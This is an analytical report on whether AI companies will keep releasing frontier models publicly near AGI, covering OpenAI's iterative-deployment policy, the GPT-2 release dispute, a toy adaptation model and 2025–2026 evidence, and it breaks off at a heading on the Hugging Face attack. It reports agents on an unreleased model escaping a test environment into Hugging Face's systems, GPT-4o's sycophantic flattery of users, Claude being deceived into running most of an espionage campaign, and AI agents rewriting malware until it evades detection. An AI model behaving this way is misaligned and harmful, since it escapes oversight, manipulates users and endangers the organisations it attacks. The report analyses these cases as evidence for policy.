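# Iterative deployment and whether AI companies will keep releasing their strongest models to the public near AGI

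## What iterative deployment means and how AI models are released

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing a series of AI systems to the public, each somewhat stronger than the last, and learning from each one before releasing the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named the policy and is its main defender. It argues that society and safety researchers can adjust more easily to several moderate steps than to one large one.

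This report is about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that rank among the most capable at a given time. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a frontier model then but would not be one today, because it tended to drift into nonsense after a few paragraphs.

OpenAI wrote the policy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) uses the term for systems "generally smarter than humans". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* relays a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft added a financial test of at least $100 billion in profit. On any of these definitions, a company near AGI has more to gain from keeping its model to itself, and outsiders could do more harm with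 the model, so the practice of public release that companies adopted with weaker models may not last.

### The ladder of access

A company can widen access to a trained model in stages, and a model may stay at one stage for months or never leave it.

The narrowest level is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that some of these models are later released to the public, while others may never be. Employees may use such a model for legal or personnel work, or to design and train its successor. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey of the field, notes that companies have become more open about external releases, but outsiders know little about how they decide on internal ones. Charnock, Moreno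 and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, make a similar complaint about models that companies already use to automate their research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to everyone else, with a safety review before each move from one stage to the next. Iterative deployment, as OpenAI has defended it since 2019, refers to external deployment.

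In a limited release, the company gives access only to selected outside partners or vetted users. GPT-3, for example, began as a private beta in 2020, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model.

The public often gets a safeguarded version of a model, which refuses or blocks some of what the model can do. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, and required stronger safeguards for its release. A safeguarded version can go to everyone or to only a few users, so who has access to a model is a separate question from which of its capabilities they can use.

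The most open kind of release is open weights, in which a company publishes the model's weights, or parameters. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and alter it.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides the same range into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, which adds components such as the training data. She finds that wider access lets more outsiders audit the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few rich organisations, but reduces the developer's control.

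That control depends mostly on what the company can take back. While the company runs a model on its own servers, it can monitor how people use the model, limit their use, cut off anyone who abuses it or shut the model down. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named this arrangement structured access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Internal deployment, limited release and general release through a website or interface all let the company withdraw access later.

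A company can only partly reverse a release. It can withdraw the model, but not what people already made with it or what rivals learned by studying its answers. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a rush of use, interest and spending across the industry. Switching ChatGPT off a month later would hardly have ended that rush.

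Releasing a model's weights openly is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove the safety filters. Vetting the people who download a model helps only somewhat, since they can pass the files on. Weights can also become public before the company releases them. In 2022, Stability AI, a British start-up, offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them within 12 days.

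### OpenAI's policy in its own documents

GPT-2 was the first large test of holding a model back. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would not release the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company released a much smaller version instead. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

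OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI could watch how people used a smaller one before deciding about the next. The intervals also gave researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more wary of what it read.

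OpenAI used the intervals between GPT-2 releases for research. Its staff monitored forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate, and four outside institutions studied the model under agreements with the company. In a Cornell University study, readers rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. When OpenAI announced the final stage, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

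At each of these stages OpenAI published a model's weights, so it could stop further releases but could not recall a version that was already public. According to OpenAI's six-month follow-up, by August more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November other developers had released larger language models, so GPT-2 was no longer the largest model available when the public got the full version.

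OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3. It kept the weights and gave access through an API, starting with a few users. It reviewed what customers planned to build, capped their usage and examined incidents afterwards. By 2022 OpenAI was calling this "continuous iteration" and said that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. This was a stronger claim than in 2019, when it had argued for spacing out releases so that research could keep pace.

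*Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the argument to AGI. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems because a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It argued that releasing weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations in which the world has one chance to get things right, and that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". But OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. It also expected to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and more cautious than many users would like.

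OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) names "iterative deployment" as a principle and contrasts two views of how AGI will arrive. If AGI arrives suddenly, today's systems are useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their apparent power warrants. If AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each system is similar enough to the next for its lessons to carry over, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second, and by its own earlier account it had done so at least two years before.

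Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the policy on 26 April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He placed it under the heading of resilience, arguing that society needs time to contend with each successive level of AI capability. He denied that it was the company's only safety strategy. He could also imagine times when OpenAI would trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience, or would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and competitors before going further. By the end of November, he and his colleagues were arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

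### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 account attributed the decision to withhold GPT-2 to the old view that AGI would arrive suddenly, and described it as an instance of "outsized caution" that iterative deployment had since replaced. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected publicly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each one, and he said that none of this rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

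The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI's stated reasons at the time were fake news, impersonation and spam, all risks from the model at hand. Its May 2019 update defined staged release as releasing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to evaluate the effects, which is very close to the later policy. Brundage is not neutral, since he co-wrote the 2019 report and was the first author of the 2022 paper. Public documents also cannot show what every staff member privately believed about AGI, but OpenAI did not publicly give a belief in sudden AGI as a reason for the decision.

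In 2026, Altman moves closer to Brundage's account by crediting GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, whereas a year earlier he had contrasted GPT-2's release with that policy. He still differs from Brundage in calling the worry "misplaced" in retrospect. But the precaution may still have been reasonable when OpenAI took it, since the company learned that GPT-2 was fairly harmless partly by releasing it slowly and observing the results. Mowshowitz makes much the same point, and adds that iterative deployment is worth having only if developers use it in part to find out when to stop.

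Brundage's larger concern was the burden of proof. He read the 2025 account as treating worries as alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, while the company keeps releasing models. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". On paper, Altman leans the other way in his 2026 text, where he promises caution under uncertainty and looser constraints as evidence accumulates. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones.

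### How far other companies share the policy

For the other large developers, there is more evidence of practice than of stated principle. Anthropic is connected to the idea through three of its founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had earlier co-written the GPT-2 announcement. In passages that Pistillo quotes from its documents, Anthropic describes a gradual process inside the company. It says it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake", and used Claude Opus 4.7 substantially in house before deploying it. Anthropic explains in these passages how a model reaches the public, but does not promise to release every model.

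Meta has a history of releasing models openly. In 2022 it offered its language model OPT-175B for download. Its current safety framework has a separate category for models available only to Meta personnel, so the company allows for the possibility of keeping some models internal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, probably an earlier one of Meta's, that lists "staged release to prepare the external ecosystem" among the ways to reduce risk. This is the statement closest to OpenAI's reasoning.

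In Solaiman's record of releases from 2018 to 2022, Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, kept systems fully closed more often than other developers. The public knew about DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen but could not use them. Google has since begun selling access to its models, and in 2025 it published a model card and a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. Selling access does not commit Google to the view that releasing models makes AI safer. If its reasons for releasing them are commercial, it could stop when doing so no longer serves its business.

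### What "continue" could mean

A company could keep announcing new public models every few months and still have abandoned most of the purpose of iterative deployment. The question of whether the policy will continue is therefore better split into three, which can have different answers. Will the public get each new frontier model? How late will it get the model? How much of the model's capability will the company have removed by then?

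A company can withhold one model and still release later ones in the same series. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. A company could also withhold a model without outsiders noticing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one interviewee predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell only cheaper models distilled from it, which are smaller and learn from the large model's output. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the matter, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public deployment. The group is small and its answers concern only that kind of model, but they show that people close to the work consider an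 end to full public release a real possibility.

The release lag is the time between a model's first internal deployment and its general release. It was about six months for GPT-4. For the full GPT-2 it was more than nine months, because OpenAI already had the model when it announced it nine months before the full release. A given lag matters more when progress is faster. If a company builds a markedly stronger model every few months, a six-month lag leaves the public adjusting to one model while employees already work with its successor. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best it offers to the public. This gap can widen even while the lag stays the same.

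It is harder to measure how much capability has been removed, because removal takes different forms. A model that only refuses to help with hacking gives the public nearly everything, while a smaller model that is worse at every task gives much less, though both may carry the same product line's name. Safeguards also limit what people can learn from a release, since they get no experience with abilities they never see. OpenAI's 2025 document allows for stricter limits if a model's risks became unacceptable. The company might open the model only to people it trusts, or withhold it and release only the tools and other technology the model had produced.

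## How gradual release is supposed to help society and safety work keep up

OpenAI defends iterative deployment with three causal claims. First, users find faults that testing missed, and developers fix them. Second, people and institutions adapt to each new capability while mistakes still do little harm. Third, voters and officials see what exists, so they can oversee it. OpenAI usually makes these claims together, but they rest on different premises, so one could be false even if the others are true.

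### Users expose faults and developers fix them

A company can test a model only in situations its staff think of, and only a limited number of times. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it, while 100 million conversations with the public will produce about a hundred cases. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can notice some of these cases, work out the cause, and change the model or the filters around it. It can then build the fix into the next model.

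Altman made this argument in August 2026, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. According to Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the conversation, he said OpenAI releases each generation of models as soon as it can, then watches for alignment failures (cases where a model does not act as its developers intended), failures of the safety systems around the model, and places where users need looser restrictions. He argued that nobody can solve the problem by cutting themselves off from reality. OpenAI had made a more modest claim in 2023, writing that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the argument from safety to capability, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company needed feedback from real work to develop its models further.

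Gradual release works only if faults do no more than tolerable harm before the company notices them. Someone must also recognise them as faults, which is harder with subtly bad advice than with an insulting reply. Developers have to fix faults about as fast as new models introduce them. The fixes also have to carry over to stronger models, because otherwise what the company learns from each release applies only to a product it is about to replace.

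AI companies can sometimes learn from a model's real behaviour without releasing it to the public. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and its staff can do that before release. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports Altman's account of how agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He called the incident the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy. The case for public release therefore depends on the faults that only a large and varied group of users brings out.

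Altman told Senra that most people in 2015 thought either that nobody would build anything like AGI within ten years or that building it would end in disaster. OpenAI has since built systems that people at the time would have considered very close to AGI, and the disaster has not come, so he thinks people should revise their forecasts. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected models as strong as today's to be fatal. It is much weaker evidence about models that surpass people, as Altman partly concedes. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he credits releasing models to real users with more safety progress than critics expected, but thinks the work will get harder because the smartest models are about to overtake the smartest people.

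### People and institutions adapt while mistakes are cheap

In its 2023 document, OpenAI said it wanted society and AI to "co-evolve", so that people could work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". For example, a school might discover that its pupils use a chatbot to write essays, and change how it sets homework before a model can do all their coursework. Adjusting takes effort, but it leaves the school better prepared for the next model.

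Altman's examples from April 2026 are about security. As models get better at finding flaws in software, he wants defenders to quickly use these models to repair open-source programs and critical infrastructure. Because very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, he wants society to develop countermeasures that work against any pathogen.

These examples support public release to different degrees. People who defend software need the model, but a company could give it to them alone through a limited release. Health agencies can prepare for an engineered disease without anyone outside the company having a model that could help design one. At most, a release would add urgency, since governments may not pay for such defences until they have seen what models can do.

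Altman told Politico in an October 2026 interview that the world should accept some bad things in order to get the benefits of AI and keep power in people's hands, as Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports in Greek. He would turn down a deal that guaranteed no big cyberattacks, misuse or scams, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with the technology. But he does not accept catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the same interview, reports that he supports legal limits and testing requirements for frontier models but opposes licensing for models a generation or two behind, even if some harm follows.

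This distinction limits the adaptation argument to harms that society can survive and repair. Altman's own rule forbids learning by release when a model might cause a catastrophe, so someone has to identify those models in advance. That is hardest for a new frontier model, because nobody has yet seen what people do with a model that strong. The policy therefore works best for models whose worst effects the developer can already bound, and a company near AGI may have fewer of those to release.

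### Voters and officials see what exists

OpenAI also wanted policymakers to "personally experience" the benefits and drawbacks of AI. A legislator who has used a model can better judge a company's claims about it than one who has only read a briefing. Altman wrote in April 2026 that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not only by AI labs. Voters can hardly take part in those decisions if only a company's staff know how capable its systems are.

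Altman also values public access because he worries about concentrated power. The Next Web reports that he named two dangers to Senra, loss of control over AI and the concentration of power in one company, model or person. He mocked the idea of a company handing out cures and cheap goods while making all the decisions about the future. A general release spreads some power as well as knowledge, though the company keeps control of the model.

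The oversight argument assumes that the public model resembles the one the company uses internally. If the company keeps a much stronger model in house, officials who try the public one will underestimate what they have to regulate. They must also act before the model they have tried is out of date. In its 2023 document, OpenAI proposed other ways to inform them, including independent audits before new releases and government insight into large training runs. An audit can cover a model that is never released to the public, but it would mostly inform officials and auditors, and voters would have to trust what they reported.

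### A small model of adaptation

The following model, created for this report, illustrates how much releasing AI in small steps could help. It is not a forecast. It separates the size of the steps from the overall pace of progress, which the arguments above tend to treat as the same thing.

Suppose public models improve by an average of g points a year on some capability scale, in equal steps, with one release every D years. Each release then adds gD points. The shortfall is the gap between what public models can do and what society has adapted to. Between releases, society closes this gap at a rate proportional to the gap's size, with a time constant τ (tau), so about 37% of it remains after a time τ.

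Over one interval between releases, the shortfall shrinks by a factor of e^(−D/τ), and the next release adds gD. If the shortfall just after one release is S, just after the next it is S × e^(−D/τ) + gD. It stops changing from one release to the next when these two values are equal, which gives

S = gD / (1 − e^(−D/τ)).

The average shortfall over the interval works out as gτ. The time between releases, D, cancels out.

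| Case | Points added per release | Shortfall just after a release | Shortfall just before the next | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every two months (g = 15, τ = 1 year) | 2.5 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 15 |
| Release every year | 15 | 23.7 | 8.7 | 15 |
| Release every three years | 45 | 47.4 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Every two months, progress half as fast (g = 7.5) | 1.25 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Every two months, adaptation twice as fast (τ = 0.5) | 2.5 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

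Smaller steps reduce the shock of each release. If, for example, banks could no longer contain AI-assisted fraud once the shortfall passed 20 points, yearly releases would push the shortfall past that point for about two months of every year, while releases every two months never would. This advantage grows with the size of the jump that a company would otherwise make. But smaller steps don't reduce the average shortfall, because society also has less time to recover from each shock.

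If large shortfalls do disproportionate harm, avoiding the peaks matters more than the average shortfall suggests. But if harm rises with the square of the shortfall, releasing every two months instead of every year lowers the average harm by about 7%, while halving the pace of progress lowers it by 75%.

The average shortfall, gτ, is the amount that public models improve in a time τ. In effect, society is on average ready for the models of τ years ago. The value of τ will differ greatly between institutions such as a software firm that can repair a flaw in days and a legislature that needs years to pass a law. For an institution with a τ of five years, the average shortfall is 75 points no matter how small the steps between the company's releases are. If the company's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones, the average shortfall against the internal models is 7.5 points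 larger.

OpenAI's best reply is that releases shorten τ. People probably adapt faster to a tool they can use than to one they have only read about. If so, releases lower the average as well as the peak. The model treats τ as fixed, so it can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

The other half of Altman's August defence concerned economic inertia. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, quotes him as saying he had expected software businesses to be "up for grabs right away" after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. That did not happen, because people kept doing the same things and buying from the same companies. According to The Next Web, Altman was grateful for this inertia because it would make the transition "smoother and slower". He compared it to the way the video-rental chain Blockbuster kept its customers for a while after Netflix began sending DVDs by post. He also admitted that he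 still does his email the old way, although he has AI that could do much of it for him.

Inertia reduces the shortfall in some ways and increases it in others. A model that few businesses use will disrupt few jobs, so the labour market changes more slowly than the models' abilities would suggest, which is like a lower g. But an organisation that is slow to adopt AI is probably also slow to defend itself against AI, which means a higher τ. Criminals can use the newest model before banks have changed their habits. Altman's point is therefore reassuring about sudden mass unemployment but much less so about cyberattacks. It is also in tension with the claim that people learn by using each release, because those who carry on as before learn little from it.

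### Scott Alexander's objection

Soon after OpenAI published its 2023 document, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He accepted that gradual change would help society and safety researchers, but objected that this argument does not support developing AI at full speed. In his view, a company that took the argument seriously would release one AI, then wait to release the next until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could.

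Alexander wrote that OpenAI was not waiting for society to adapt to one release before moving on to the next. It had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Nobody, he argued, thought that society had even partly adapted to any of them. In his view, OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it did not do years of research in secret and then release everything at once.

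Alexander also thought that chatbots, even if harmless themselves, could do harm by bringing dangerous AI closer. OpenAI's success drew money and talent into the field. Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved its expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but if the new date was right, alignment researchers had eight years to do their work instead of twenty.

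The model supports his central point, since smaller releases alone leave the average shortfall unchanged. It also shows how much his proposal would slow capability growth. Suppose the steps stay at 2.5 points and the time constant at one year, but developers wait until society has closed 95% of each shortfall before the next release. Releases then come three years apart, the shortfall never exceeds 2.6 points, and capability grows at about one eighteenth of the original pace. Waiting only until society has closed half of each shortfall still cuts the pace to about a quarter of the original.

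That is a serious loss if stronger AI would cure diseases, and the model includes none of those benefits. It also assumes that every developer waits. If only one company waits, the AI available to the public keeps improving and society gains little. OpenAI therefore needs further reasons to justify its speed, and Alexander needs a way to get the whole field to slow down.

### OpenAI's reasons for moving early

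OpenAI did offer such a reason in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* distinguishes how soon AGI arrives from takeoff speed, which is how fast AGI then develops into something more powerful. Many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. They expected an early start to make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang".

A compute overhang is a surplus of computing power that developers have not yet learned to use well. If companies stopped improving AI for some years while chip factories kept running, the hardware for a large leap would already exist when someone resumed the work or found a much better training method. If developers use new hardware as it arrives, each further advance has to wait for more chips and data centres, which take time to build. In the model above, a two-year pause would reduce the average shortfall from 15 points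 to about 2. If the missed progress then arrived all at once, the shortfall would jump to about 32.

In Alexander's version of this argument, people can probably cope with an AI a little smarter than themselves, so they should want a long interval between an AI with an IQ of, say, 200 and one with an IQ of 1,000. If researchers have already found the easy improvements in algorithms, the AI with an IQ of 200 can't quickly reach 1,000 by finding them itself. It would need far more hardware, and outsiders would probably notice someone assembling it.

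The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a pause in training leaves a surplus of computing power only if the supply of chips keeps growing. OpenAI itself suggested in 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, which would reduce the surplus. Buying more hardware increases it. Altman wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which he justified by the wish to spread prosperity. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, so little of it stands idle. But a company can move chips from serving customers to training or running a better model, and the more chips it has, the larger the leap a new method would allow. Even if an early start makes the takeoff slower, the years of preparation lost could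 be worth more than the time gained.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also describes two other arguments he had heard in debates and guessed might lie behind OpenAI's policy. In the first, a careful company is two years ahead of its rivals and can use that lead only once, by slowing down. Researchers learn more from a nearly dangerous model than from a weak one, so the company should wait until its models are nearly dangerous before slowing down. Alexander replied that such leads do not last. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's pace had mainly moved the whole field forward. The alignment researchers he spoke to said that existing models already gave them plenty to study.

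The other argument is that an early accident could serve as a fire alarm. At some point an AI will do something frightening enough to bring governments and companies together, and it would be better for this to happen five years before AI becomes extremely dangerous than five months before. The events of 2026 give this some support. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI was "in a different league now". Dnews reports that OpenAI has since backed stricter state safety laws than it had previously accepted, and that Altman has agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the need to slow work on the strongest models. But the incident involved an unreleased model, so it supports developing AI early more than it supports releasing it to the public. Nobody knows whether it came years or months before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

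All of these arguments involve giving up time now to gain time later, and Alexander doubted that the companies would use the later time as promised. They would have to put safety ahead of products just when those products became most valuable. Altman says he would do this. He told Fortune, in an interview relayed by Mint, that he was prepared to tell investors that OpenAI had to make a decision "extremely against your financial interest". There is now some evidence that the company will make such sacrifices, since it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and later said that this had come "at a real competitive cost". But in the same statement, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, which shows the weakness of relying on one company's restraint.

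The remedy OpenAI proposed in November 2026 comes closer to Alexander's rule than anything in the 2023 document. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI said the test for the first threshold should centre on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because that had become harder as models grew more capable. The rule would hold back development as well as release, and would apply to OpenAI's rivals too. But it would require only safeguards, whereas Alexander would also have made developers wait until society had adapted to the previous model.

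## What releases have taught, and what they missed

By the end of 2026, there were enough documented cases to check OpenAI's three claims. Some cases support the policy, but the most serious incidents of the year came from models the public had never used.

### A fault that users exposed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

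OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

User feedback was also part of the cause. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The company initially assessed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. A developer can therefore draw the wrong lesson from user feedback even when it has a lot of it.

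Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the sycophancy clearly went against the company's written rules for its models. OpenAI already knew sycophancy was bad and could have written a test for it before launch. It would have been harder to learn in advance how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. The company added sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and said it would now block a launch over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability.

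This is close to how OpenAI says the policy should work. The company noticed the fault within days, rolled back the update and changed its procedures. The harm is harder to judge. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company did not estimate how many of them the update had harmed.

### What attackers did with released models

AI companies also look for people who use their models to harm others, and they publish some of what they find. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and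 succeeded in a few cases. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and Claude did 80 to 90% of it, although it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. It then built better classifiers (programs that flag malicious use). Its own evaluations had already shown Claude's hacking abilities doubling in six months, but it had not expected attackers to use them at scale so quickly. Before releasing a model, a company can measure its abilities but can't easily predict who will use them, against whom and how soon. Anthropic learned this from a public release, and some of the harm fell on organisations that had not agreed to take the risk. It argued that it should keep releasing models because defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators had used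 Claude to analyse the evidence.

Ten months later the method had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports the same method among every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One reason is that anyone can now download software that automates many of the steps. Anthropic could improve its own defences after the 2025 campaign, but attackers elsewhere were also learning.

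Some evidence suggests that lessons carried over to later models. Anthropic found no one using Claude Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, for malicious hacking, and the only misuse of them it reports is one case of illicit distillation. It says safeguards greatly reduce how much Mythos can help an attacker. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and attackers had little reason to try to get past the strongest models' safeguards while weaker models were good enough for their purposes.

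Misuse reports can also help other defenders. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and some of the results went into the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

### How quickly firms and institutions have adjusted

The most regular measure of AI use by American businesses is a Census Bureau survey that asks every two weeks whether they have used it in the past two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The rise sped up, from 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks to 4.8 in the next 24. At the later rate, half of all firms would be using AI in about two and a half years.

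Readings from outside this period are not strictly comparable. Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", while the question that replaced it covers any business function (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Willison also shows that large firms are well ahead, with about 41% of those with at least 250 employees using AI by early October, up from around 30% in February.

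Firms predict their own adoption of AI fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, with use expected to reach 22% within six months. The July survey recorded almost exactly that share. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. So businesses are not adopting AI faster than they planned, but they could still be unprepared for what other people do with it.

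Firms can use AI without having adjusted to it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that about half of the AI-using firms in a February survey appeared not to use it for any specified task, and that only 2% of employers had cut jobs because of it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI. This is much higher than the rate in the February survey, probably because the samples and questions differed. Even so, executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

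Rules for using AI also seem to lag behind its use. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had completed the bank's training programme. Among those using AI, about 74% had no formal policy on how employees could use it. Owners who choose to take such training are not typical, and other owners may well be less prepared.

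Educational institutions have taken years to respond. Minnesota State University Moorhead opened an institute to teach applied AI in autumn 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. The University of Minnesota's professional development arm began offering an introductory course in 2026. Most businesses that applied for training grants in South Dakota wanted basic AI literacy. Tran also found that advanced courses are hard to offer because they quickly go out of date, so faster progress makes some of these institutions' earlier work obsolete.

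AI lets both defenders and attackers of computer systems act much faster. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around new defences faster than defenders can build them. In another case, criminals went from one stolen login credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. These are selected examples, so they don't show how quickly defenders respond in general.

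Most firms could not have started using AI without some form of public access. But these figures don't show whether small steps are easier to adapt to than one large one, because they cover a period when many models were released in quick succession and include no comparison group that got the same capabilities all at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

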